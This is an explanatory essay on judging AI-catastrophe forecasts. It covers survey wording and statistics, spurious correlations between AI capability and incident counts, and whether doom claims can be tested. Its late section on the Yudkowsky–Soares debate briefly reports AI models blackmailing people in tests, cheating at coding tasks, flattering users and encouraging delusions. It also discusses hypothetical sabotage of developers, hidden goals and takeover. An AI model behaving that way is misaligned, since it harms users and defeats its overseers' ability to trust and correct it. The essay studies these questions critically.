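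The lower answer is not necessarily better. It implies that AI is a hundred times less likely to end humanity this century than lightning is to kill a given person. Most of the graduates probably had no firm belief about the probability until somebody asked. If so, their 2% and their 1 in 30 million are equally weak evidence about the risk.

The results of other public surveys depend heavily on which summary is reported. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI among American adults was around 1%, while the median was about 15%. A journalist could truthfully report either as the typical view. Some percentages from surveys about extinction measure how many people name a risk, not how likely they think it is. For the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, researchers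 asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a hundred years, without mentioning AI, and 24% named AI, robots or something similar.

### A lecture audience at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him on stage and raised counterarguments. The two men surveyed the audience before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who completed both surveys.

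Respondents estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. They had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. Someone who expects governments to intervene can answer 70% on that assumption and still have a much lower overall estimate.

Audience members chose among seven ranges instead of writing their own number, and 70% is the midpoint of the 60% to 80% range. One range covered everything below 5%, so Kestin and Soares would have counted both a 4% belief and a 1 in 30 million belief as 2.5%.

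The wide ranges also make the change look bigger than it was, because a few people near the middle can shift the median by a whole range. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The audience was unusual even before the talk. About 180 people chose to attend an evening event about a book with that title, and the results cover roughly half of them. Of those, 42 said they had already heard or read a great deal about the argument or knew it at expert level. Kestin and Soares also asked whether "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, a sentence they took from a 2023 public statement by the Center for AI Safety. Before the talk, 93% agreed. When pollsters used the same sentence, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023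 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. The wording was the same each time, so it cannot explain those gaps. The date may explain part of the difference, but much of it must come from who was answering.

The survey is better evidence about persuasion. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates after the talk, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to report more worry after such a talk, even anonymously. Still, an hour of argument probably did change some newcomers' minds, which is a reason to check what a newcomer had just heard when they gave an estimate before citing it.

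### "Half of AI researchers"

A much more popular survey number is that half of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. It comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the 2022 and 2023 results together in October 2025, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2022 they wrote to researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 (17%) took part. In 2023 they expanded to six publication venues, which gave them 18,459 working email addresses, and received 2,778 responses (15%).

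Every respondent got a general question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also got one of three questions, chosen at random, about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

| Event in the 2023 question | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
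|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, if such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The question about control was the only one to which a majority of respondents answered 10% or higher. In 2022, only 162 people answered that version, and their median was also 10%. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

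The answers are also inconsistent with each other. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Yet the researchers who were asked the narrower question gave higher estimates, perhaps because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. Someone who quotes 51% has picked the version of the question that got the highest answers.

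Grace and colleagues write "at least" 10% in their summary and "greater than" 10% in the body of the paper. "At least" must be correct, because if 51% of people had answered above 10%, the median would also have been above 10%, and it wasn't. The difference can matter because people like round numbers, and many may have answered exactly 10%.

The popular version also shortens "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "extinction". In *FAQ*, a defence of the surveys she led, Grace (2025) concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the fraction is low, since several respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments.

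Writers can also mislead by quoting a mean without the median. On the broad question about AI advances, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the hundred-year question as a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4%, omitting the median of 5% and the fact that the question also covered disempowerment. A reader would naturally take 14.4% for the typical researcher's estimate, but it is nearly three times the median.

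Survey organisers sometimes misdescribe their own results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030, and initially reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected its report after readers objected, according to the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

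Wording affected the researchers' dates as well. In the 2023 survey, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify, though the questions also had different introductions. On the task question, people asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities in fixed years implied 34 years.

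### The researchers who did not reply

Because only 15% of the invited researchers responded, the share of all those invited who would have answered 10% or above could be anywhere from about 8% to about 93%. The low figure assumes that everyone who didn't respond would have answered below 10%, and the high figure assumes that they would all have answered 10% or above. Both figures assume that the 661 people who answered the question about control represent all the respondents.

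Neither extreme is likely, but even a moderate bias would undermine the slogan. If researchers who see at least a 10% risk were twice as likely to take part as the others, 51% of respondents would correspond to 34% of those invited.

Grace gives good reasons to doubt a bias of that size. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts offered payment, which gave people without strong opinions a reason to reply. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought only a little or very little about those effects also gave a median of 5%. This last result is the most persuasive, because people who have hardly considered a subject are unlikely to take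 a survey to promote their view of it.

She is less convincing on whether researchers would also give tiny numbers if they answered in odds. She argues that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001%, and feels obliged to give a whole number, would type 0 or 1, not 5. But the college graduates' median for extinction from any cause was 5%, and it later fell to 1 in 15 million. She also points out that researchers who have thought more about AI's effects, and so have had more time to come across examples of rare events, give similar or slightly higher estimates. This is some evidence, but people who find the danger plausible may also be more inclined to think about it. Grace and colleagues accept that their participants might show a similar effect, perhaps a weaker one because of their training.

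The surveys do refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. In 2023, 58% of respondents, more than 1,500 published researchers, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That count holds however the non-respondents would have answered. Most of these researchers also thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of all respondents, 68% held that view, and nearly half of those optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

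The figures are now three years old. Grace wrote in October 2025 that a 2024 survey was complete and its results were "coming soon", but by May 2026 the AI Impacts blog had posted nothing further. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This result and the 2023 survey, in which 35% chose slower progress, do not show that opinion has shifted, because the 2023 question asked which speed would make researchers feel most optimistic about humanity's future. A person can prefer a slower pace without supporting measures to bring it about, and that preference is not an estimate of the risk.

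### Details to recover before using a survey number

Before repeating a survey number, a reader needs to know the exact question, any condition attached to it, the forecast's deadline and the required answer format. The reader also needs to know who received the survey, how many replied, and whether the figure is a mean, a median or a share of respondents. Without these details, the reader can't soundly compare the number with one from another survey.

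The slogan about half of AI researchers is less dramatic when its details are restored. In an October 2023 survey, 51% of 661 researchers gave at least a 10% chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would at some point cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Of those invited, 15% took the survey.

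## Do two rising curves show that one drives the other?

Some catastrophe forecasts start from measurements instead of opinions. A writer plots two rising lines on one chart, such as the abilities of AI systems and the number of AI incidents in the news. The writer reports a correlation of 0.9 or more, concludes that greater ability causes more harm, and extends the lines to predict a disaster.

The chart may show a coupling, in which a change in one quantity causes a change in the other, or only a common trend, in which both quantities move in the same direction over the same period. The correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, can be very high in either case.

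### Two unrelated straight lines

Imagine two series, *x* and *y*, that have nothing to do with each other. Each rises by 1 per period and also contains random noise with a variance of 1:

xₜ = t + eₜ

yₜ = t + uₜ

Here *t* is the number of the period, from 1 to *n*, and the noise terms *e* and *u* are independent of each other and from one period to the next. The correlation is the covariance of the two series, which measures how far they vary together, divided by the product of their standard deviations. The numbers from 1 to *n* have a variance of:

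V = (n² − 1) / 12

Noise adds 1 to this, so each series has a variance of about V + 1. The noise terms are unrelated, so the covariance comes entirely from the trend and is about V. The correlation is therefore:

r ≈ V / (V + 1)

For 12 periods, V is 11.9 and the correlation is about 0.92. For 24 periods, V is 47.9 and the correlation is about 0.98. The longer record raises the correlation, although the two series are still unrelated. Noisier series take more periods to reach the same correlation. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the formula becomes V / (V + 9).

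| Periods | Correlation, noise of 1 | Correlation, noise of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| 24 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 48 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

A strong trend can even hide a relationship in the opposite direction. Suppose that whenever *x* is above its trend line, *y* is below its trend line by the same amount. The covariance falls only from V to V − 1, so over 24 periods the correlation is still 0.96. The econometrician Johansen (2007) shows in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series* that when two series have straight trends, their correlation approaches 1 or −1 as the series get longer, regardless of how their fluctuations are related.

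Taking the change from each period to the next removes the trend:

xₜ − xₜ₋₁ = 1 + eₜ − eₜ₋₁

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = 1 + uₜ − uₜ₋₁

The slope is now a constant, which cannot contribute to a correlation, and the noise terms are independent, so the changes are uncorrelated. With only 11 changes, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.3 or −0.3, but it will shrink towards zero as the record grows, while the correlation between the levels climbs towards 1. The same reasoning applies to quantities that grow by a steady percentage, as many measures of AI do, because their logarithms rise in a straight line.

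### Series that wander

Many series drift up or down for long stretches without a fixed slope. The simplest example is a random walk, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. Two independent random walks often seem related because each has usually drifted up or down by the end of the record.

The statistician Yule (1926) gave the classic example in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*. Between 1866 and 1911, the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England fell, and so did the death rate, with a correlation of 0.9512. By the ordinary test, the odds against this arising by chance were many millions to one, yet Yule considered the correlation "simply sheer nonsense".

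The ordinary test assumes that each year's figure is independent of the previous year's. But a country's death rate is usually close to the previous year's, so 46 years of data contain far fewer than 46 independent observations. Yule disliked the usual explanation, that both series shared the influence of time. He argued that time causes nothing and that the phrase wrongly suggests a hidden third cause. He thought the correlation was a fluke that would disappear over a much longer record.

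He demonstrated the problem with artificial series of ten terms. When every term was an independent random number, 600 correlations between unrelated series had a standard deviation of 0.32. When each term was the running total of such numbers, which makes a random walk, the standard deviation rose to 0.51. When the changes were also related to each other, so that one rise tended to follow another, 58% of the correlations were above 0.8 or below −0.8. AI data most resemble this third kind of series, since growth in computing power, users or news coverage in one year usually continues into the next.

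Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, tested how often standard methods would find a relationship that did not exist. They generated unrelated random walks of 50 periods and tried to explain one walk using between one and five others. They ran each version 100 times with a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time.

| Unrelated explanatory series | False alarms, levels | Average corrected R², levels | False alarms, changes |
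|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 8% |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 2% |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 6% |

The corrected R² is the share of the variation that the explanatory series seem to account for, adjusted for the number of series. It averaged 0.59 with five irrelevant series. Granger and Newbold also cite a study of British consumer spending from 1947 to 1962, where using investment-type spending and the money supply as the explanatory series gave a corrected R² of 0.99. When the same researcher used yearly changes instead, it fell to −0.03.

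A longer record would have solved Yule's problem if his series eventually swung back, but it does not help with random walks. In *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* (2017), Ernst, Shepp and Wyner derived the exact standard deviation of the correlation between two independent Wiener processes, the continuous version of random walks. It is about 0.49. In their simulation of walks with 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. For 10,000 independent observations, the standard deviation would have been about 0.01.

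Other measures of association have the same weakness. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients use only the rank order of the values, which reduces the influence of extreme ones. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, prove that neither converges to zero as the walks get longer. Spearman's has a standard deviation of about 0.47 and Kendall's of about 0.33. With 2,000 observations, the usual tests gave false alarms for about 94% of unrelated pairs. A Spearman correlation of 0.044 passes the usual test at that length, but Xie and Zhu needed a threshold of about 0.81 to keep false alarms at 5%.

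The same two statisticians also studied distance correlation, which can detect curved relationships that the ordinary coefficient misses. In Zhu and Xie (2026), *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, distance correlation averaged 0.50 for unrelated walks of 5,000 steps, but only 0.025 for the steps themselves. They also tried a shuffling test, which repeatedly scrambles the order of one series and checks how often the scrambled version fits as well as the original. For walks of 500 and 2,000 steps, this test wrongly found a relationship in all 300 trials. Scrambling destroys the drift that caused the high correlation, so the scrambled series are not a fair comparison.

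### AI capability and reported incidents

The AI Incident Database is an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. It recorded fewer than 100 cases a year until 2022, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Capability has risen much faster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, which would be an eightfold rise in a year.

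The two quantities will be correlated because both rose. Annual data for 2023 to 2025 would give only three points, and any two series that rise at both steps have a correlation above 0.5. A chart of these numbers is therefore almost no evidence that greater capability makes AI more harmful.

At least three things can raise the number of reports, as Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain. AI may cause more harm each time people use it, people may use it more, or a larger share of the harm may get reported. In simplified form:

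reported incidents = uses × harmful incidents per use × share reported

If use triples, harm per use halves and the share of harm that gets reported doubles, the number of reports triples even though each use is half as dangerous. Greater capability might still have caused part of the rise by attracting more users, but that would not mean that more capable systems are more dangerous to use.

Trout and colleagues tried to adjust for growth in AI use. Trout, the lead author, works for a company that insures AI. They built an incident index from database entries, lawsuits and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the number of accounts banned. Their usage index combined numbers of users, messages, computation and business spending. With 2023 set to 1, incidents reached 3.77 in 2025 and usage reached 19.26, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They take this as a sign that AI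 is becoming more reliable per unit of use.

A writer could cite the near-quadrupling of incidents to alarm readers or the 80% fall in reported incidents per use to reassure them. But the fall depends on both harm per use and the share of harm that is reported. Even with no change in harm per use, a drop in the share reported to about a fifth of its old level would produce the same fall. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting has outweighed the effect of greater media attention, which weakens their reassuring conclusion. However, companies have also invested more in detecting misuse, which inflates the incident index. The size of the fall also depends on the data used: when Trout and colleagues compared only OpenAI's moderation actions with messages to ChatGPT, the ratio fell by just 12.5% between 2024 and 2025.

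The share of AI harms that enters an incident database could change a lot without anyone noticing. Someone has to recognise a harm as an AI failure, someone has to report it, the report has to reach the database, and the case has to fit the database's definition. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes these steps as a funnel in which the biases multiply. If half of all cases get through each of the four steps, one in sixteen enters the database. If the share at each step rises to 60%, the number of entries roughly doubles with no change in harm.

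Media coverage strongly affects which cases are recorded. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that news-based collections favour cases that are new, emotive or deadly. They also overrepresent large companies and other AI organisations from English-speaking countries, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its totals count reports rather than separate failures. Totals for past years are also provisional because editors keep adding old cases, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

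A measure that doesn't depend on the news shows a less dramatic change. In a survey of business leaders by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025, while entries in the AI Incident Database rose by 55%. However, among the organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, so the survey doesn't rule out that the problem got worse.

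The type of incident also matters. The AI Index's examples from 2025 are a chatbot that produced antisemitic posts, a romance scam that used deepfake videos of an actor, and fake shopping websites. Even if someone proved that greater AI capability causes more incidents like these, we could not derive a probability of human extinction from that.

### Many components are not many witnesses

A forecaster may try to strengthen the argument by combining many measures into an index. But if ten measures of AI capability rise along with incidents and all follow the same trend, they provide little more evidence than one would, because they mostly reflect the same growth in AI during those years.

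Averaging can raise the correlation between two series even when they are unrelated. The unrelated straight lines from earlier had a correlation of 0.92 over 12 periods. If each line is replaced with the average of ten lines that have the same slope and independent noise, the trend remains but the variance of the noise falls to a tenth. The correlation then rises to V / (V + 0.1), or 0.99. Granger and Newbold's results show a similar problem, since each irrelevant series they added raised the average fit.

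Removing components from the ratio does not solve this problem. Trout and colleagues recalculated their ratio without one or two of its nine component series, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. This is good evidence that no single series produced the fall. But the versions share most of their series, so a problem that affects most of the incident series, such as underreporting, would affect nearly every version.

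Separate databases can also share a source. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers cases automatically from news in many languages, counted a record 435 in January 2026. The AI Index cites this monitor's rise alongside the AI Incident Database's. Both databases depend heavily on news coverage, so a surge of media interest in AI would raise both counts. Hospital injury records or insurance claims would be a more independent check, because journalists do not decide what goes into them.

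Anyone reading a composite risk index, including the clocks in the news, can therefore ask how many of its components would have risen just because AI became more common.

### What would support a coupling

The easiest first step is to compare changes in the two curves. If capability affects incidents quickly, months with unusually large gains in capability should come just before months with unusually large increases in incidents. Annual totals provide too few data points for this test. With 11 year-to-year changes, a correlation has to be above about 0.60 or below about -0.60 to pass the usual 5% test, so only a very strong link would show up. An analyst should also choose the delay between cause and effect in advance, because trying every delay from one month to two years will probably produce a good match by chance.

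When two series each drift over time, analysts can test whether they are cointegrated, meaning that some combination of them, such as the gap between them, keeps returning to a steady level. Johansen's example is the interest rates of Australia and the United States between 1972 and 1991. Both drifted, but the Australian rate kept returning to about three percentage points above the American one. Each quarter, the Australian rate closed about 17% of any departure from that gap, while the American rate showed no clear response. If the gap grew to five points, for instance, the Australian rate would tend to fall by about a third of a point in the next quarter.

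The simple correlation between the two rates was only 0.60, which unrelated random walks often reach. The cointegration analysis showed much more, including which rate adjusted to the other. But a steady gap is evidence of a link only if both series wander as random walks do. The gap between the unrelated straight lines is also steady, because subtracting one from the other cancels the trend and leaves noise. Cointegrated series may also both be following a third, such as the number of AI users. And the test needs a long record, so it can't be used on three annual totals.

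A proposed mechanism helps if it predicts details that a common trend does not. If better voice cloning causes more fraud, telephone fraud should increase more than postal fraud, and the increase should begin after the tools became available. A mechanism that someone invents after seeing the chart is weak evidence. Yule remarked that with "a little ingenuity and good-will" people can rationalise almost anything, and joked that an enthusiast could blame both of his falling lines on the spread of scientific thinking.

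Comparing systems or places is often more informative than comparing two curves. If a company launches a feature in one country a year before another, any harm the feature causes should rise a year earlier there. Worldwide growth in media interest would affect both countries, so it could not easily explain the delay. Researchers can also compare a system that gained an ability with a similar one that did not, if they know how much people used each.

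Self-driving cars are one case with good data for this. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and the state also records the miles driven. Abraham and colleagues could therefore calculate incidents per mile and compare news-based counts with mandatory reports. They had no comparable data for deepfakes, so they estimated use by counting how many people had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on the software site GitHub, and estimated media attention from Google searches. They judge that statistical models of this kind cannot measure risk on their own, and recommend that experts use them to decide whether a type of harm is rare, spreading or under control.

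Predicting new data is the hardest test to pass by luck. An analyst could fit an equation relating AI capability to incidents using data up to the end of 2025, publish it, and use it to forecast incidents in each month of 2026. The forecast should be more accurate than one based only on past incident counts. If including capability doesn't improve accuracy, the equation has probably just captured the trend that capability and incidents share.

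### How a real link can disappear

Someone who has learned to distrust common trends can make the opposite mistake and conclude that two series are unrelated because their changes are uncorrelated. The straight-line example shows why this is wrong. Suppose that *t* is the true capability of AI, that *x* measures it imperfectly, and that harm, *y*, really does rise by 1 whenever true capability rises by 1. The equations are exactly the same as before:

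xₜ = t + eₜ

yₜ = t + uₜ

The levels have a correlation of 0.92 after 12 periods and the changes are uncorrelated, as they were when the series were unrelated. Capability rose by the same amount in every period, so it added the same amount to harm each time, and its effect on the changes in harm was a constant. No calculation on these two series alone can show whether the link is real.

A slow link between capability and harm is hard to detect by comparing their changes, even when capability rises unevenly. Suppose that true capability is a random walk whose steps have a variance of 0.1, that harm follows it exactly, and that both measurements contain errors with a variance of 1. The correlation between the measured changes is only 0.1 / (0.1 + 2), or about 0.05. An analyst would need more than a thousand periods to have a reasonable chance of detecting this correlation, even though the two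 quantities would never drift apart.

The interest rates show the same problem in real data. An analyst who looked only at quarterly changes would leave out the gap between the two rates, which pulled the Australian rate back. Zhu and Xie also caution that a test on changes answers a different question from a test on levels. Granger and Newbold recommended using changes for series that drift, but they said this would not always solve the problem and advised researchers to model both levels and changes and interpret the results together.

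Johansen cites the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of two rising series with no causal connection, the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain. Johansen also discusses a correlation of 0.88 between global temperature and the rate of sea level rise, and doubts that anyone can interpret it properly because the data have trends. Yet warming does raise the sea, because water expands as it heats and melting ice adds more of it. Scientists would know this without the correlation, from physics and from direct measurements of oceans and ice. Likewise, the shared trend in AI capability and AI incidents makes a chart of the two weak evidence that one drives the other, but it doesn't show that greater capability is safe.

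## Could anything show that the forecast was wrong?

An analyst who uses an equation to predict next year's AI incidents will learn within a year or so whether it works. Many people who forecast an AI catastrophe never face such a test, because of how they word the forecast or how they treat later evidence.

### Ways to avoid a test

Forecasters often leave out the deadline. *Counting arguments and AI* quotes the central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The claim includes no date for building the superintelligence and no limit on how long the deaths might take, so it can't be proved wrong by any number of years passing without a catastrophe.

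Some forecasts don't define the event they predict. If the makers of a doomsday clock don't explain what would happen at midnight, nobody can tell whether the clock was wrong. Careful researchers have trouble with definitions too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". A reader asked whether that included people who follow the advice of AI systems that serve their interests, or people who gradually turn themselves into AIs.

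Hedging verbs can make even a clear event with a deadline untestable, as "could" does in Coxon's warning about the end of the decade.

Forecast dates can also change. For example, a refit of von Foerster's population formula on a web page gave a different date for doomsday. Changing a date in response to evidence is good practice, as long as the forecaster counts the old date as a miss.

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, some people say the warning prevented it. The millennium bug (Y2K) shows how hard such claims are to judge. A sceptic in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, cited Y2K as an example of groundless doom scenarios. But engineers had spent years repairing software before 2000, so those who raised the alarm can reply that their warnings worked. Finding out who is right would require comparing organisations that made the repairs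 with similar ones that did not. A forecaster can prevent this argument by giving two numerical forecasts, one with precautions and one without.

Finally, people can treat a lack of visible trouble as proof of hidden danger. Conspiracy theories are often said to survive because believers take evidence against the conspiracy as a sign that it goes deeper. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes this explanation but reports that conversations full of evidence still weaken such beliefs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls a milder case from AI, an offhand remark he overheard in 2018. The speaker said he would accept empirical arguments for concern about a certain danger but only theoretical arguments for comfort.

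If a forecast defines the event and sets a deadline, one outcome still can't refute its probability, but the outcomes of many such forecasts show how well calibrated the forecaster is. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts P(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a merchant who studied London's parish death records in 1662. Graunt found that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six, and anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. Nobody can check a P(doom) that way, but the person who gives one can still say which earlier events would change it.

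### What quiet years count for

Evidence that could raise a belief must also be able to lower it. A person's probability for a claim *H* is an average of what she would believe after seeing some evidence *E* and what she would believe after not seeing it, weighted by how likely each is:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

If seeing a piece of evidence would raise a forecaster's estimate, not seeing it must lower her estimate. Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and thinks there is a 40% chance that researchers will catch an AI system sabotaging its developers' work next year. If that discovery would raise her estimate to 30%, a year without it must lower her estimate to 13.3%. If she thought the discovery only 1% likely, a year without it would lower her estimate only to 19.9%.

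The forecaster may believe that calm is a bad sign, for instance because dangerous systems would take more care to look harmless. But then she would have to find open sabotage reassuring, because she can't treat both as bad news.

The same reasoning shows how much quiet years should count as evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance of an AI catastrophe within five years, and so a 30% chance of five quiet years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of a single quiet year is the fifth root of 0.30, or 78.6%, so the yearly risk is about 21%. A second forecaster puts the yearly risk at 1%. The last column of the table shows the probability a reader should give to the first forecaster being right, after starting at 50% for each.

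| Quiet years | Chance of this at 21% a year | Chance of this at 1% a year | Belief in the 21% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.6% | 99.0% | 44% |
| 3 | 48.6% | 97.0% | 33% |
| 5 | 30.0% | 95.1% | 24% |
| 10 | 9.0% | 90.4% | 9% |

Three years without a catastrophe halve the odds in favour of the gloomier forecast, from even to 1 to 2. After five quiet years, the reader should still give it about one chance in four. The ten-year row applies to a forecaster who repeats "70% within five years" every January. Her latest deadline is always five years away, but each forecast implied a high risk for the year ahead, so ten quiet years are strong evidence against her.

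Quiet years are much weaker evidence against the forecast if the danger begins only when AI systems pass some level of ability. Suppose the forecaster's 21% a year applies only above that level, and everyone agrees that no system reached it in the three years. Her forecast then gave three quiet years a probability of 100%, and the odds move by just 3%, in her favour. If there was instead an even chance that some system had already passed the level at the start, her forecast gave three quiet years a probability of 74%, halfway between 100% and 49%. The odds favouring her forecast over her rival's then fall by about a quarter instead of a half.

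A forecaster can fairly include a threshold if she explains beforehand how to recognise it and when she expects it. If she expects it by 2028 and it hasn't been reached by then, she was wrong about the date. She is moving the date if she decides after every quiet year that the threshold must be a little higher.

### Can anyone test the case for certain doom?

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument has a threshold of this kind, and their critics say it leaves nothing to check beforehand. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that a theory about how AI training works should make predictions about current systems, and they call one that doesn't "functionally unfalsifiable". They do not demand evidence from a hostile superintelligence that already exists. The three are not neutral, since they published the essay for their AI company, Mechanize, and begin it by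 noting that their own critics expect their work to destroy the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training gives an AI system strange drives that its makers neither want nor foresee, much as evolution gave people a taste for ice cream. In an online appendix, they list cases they think fit this theory. AI models have blackmailed people in tests, cheated at coding tasks, flattered users excessively and encouraged delusions, and the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are rare and that the traits they show, such as antisemitism, are human rather than alien.

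*Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a point-by-point reply by S.K., cites odder behaviour, such as one model's obsession with spirals, which almost no human shares. S.K. adds that human-like drives would be little comfort, because plenty of Germans came to support the Nazis. Neither side had written down in advance what an "alien" drive would look like, so each can cite the same behaviour as evidence. A useful test would need definitions of "alien" and "human-like" drives, and a prediction from each camp about unreleased models.

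The two sides also disagree about how strongly good behaviour suggests good goals. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a friendly chatbot is weak evidence of friendly goals, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many motives could lead her to share food, including a plot to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

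The cookie story is a good objection to anyone who infers a plot from kindness alone, but it doesn't show that kindness from a chatbot is as informative as kindness from a colleague. People know a lot about other people's motives, and nobody selected the colleague from thousands of candidates for her ability to seem nice. If training would produce friendly talk whatever an AI system's goals were, the talk should hardly change anyone's estimate in either direction. In that case, Yudkowsky and Soares have to base their near-certainty on theory.

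Barnett and colleagues also argue that the theory would most naturally predict frequent plots against humanity, but people rarely if ever catch models plotting. S.K. replies that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. This is the threshold argument again, and it is a fair reply. But a theory that predicts good behaviour from weak systems gets no support from that behaviour. And if the blackmail and cheating count as evidence for the theory, models that behave better in the same tests must count against it, at least slightly.

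Barnett and colleagues challenge the theory itself in their essay, so a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy was not quite right to complain that they accept only empirical evidence. They say evolution could shape human motives only through the genome, which holds far less information than a brain. Gradient descent, the standard method of training AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly, so they expect a closer match between training and behaviour. They compare it to raising a child in a culture that condemns lending at interest, where the child will predictably grow up to condemn it too. S.K. objects that people often break the sexual morals they grew up with.

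The most important disagreement is over whether engineers will get more than one attempt at making powerful AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares say that safety methods must work the first time an AI system is powerful enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems are hard to control but unable to take over, rather like Microsoft today, and people have time to find and fix problems. S.K. responds with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a fictional company improves its models step by step and fails to notice that one of them has acquired the wrong goals. A story can't show that this will happen, but it does suggest checking whether researchers find serious faults in each generation of AI before they build the next, and whether their repairs last.

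The optimistic view needs such a test as much as the pessimistic one. If nothing before the threshold could count against "we will be able to fix problems as they arise", that claim is no more testable than the claim that everyone will die. Two people can also agree about every AI system up to the threshold and disagree only about what follows, in which case no earlier observation will show who is right. Barnett and colleagues have good reason to reject near-certainty that rests on so few successful predictions. But the claim that everyone will die may still be true, even though its final test would come too late to help anybody.

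### Changes of mind that people can see coming

When a company releases a much better AI model, some people who had dismissed the risk of catastrophe start to worry. Carlsmith argued in 2023 that this makes little sense if they had expected the improvement, because they could have worried beforehand.

People can consistently expect their estimates to rise, but not by much on average. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that a coming model will be frighteningly clever. She would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is, and at 10% if it isn't. Her estimate today should be 42%:

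0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

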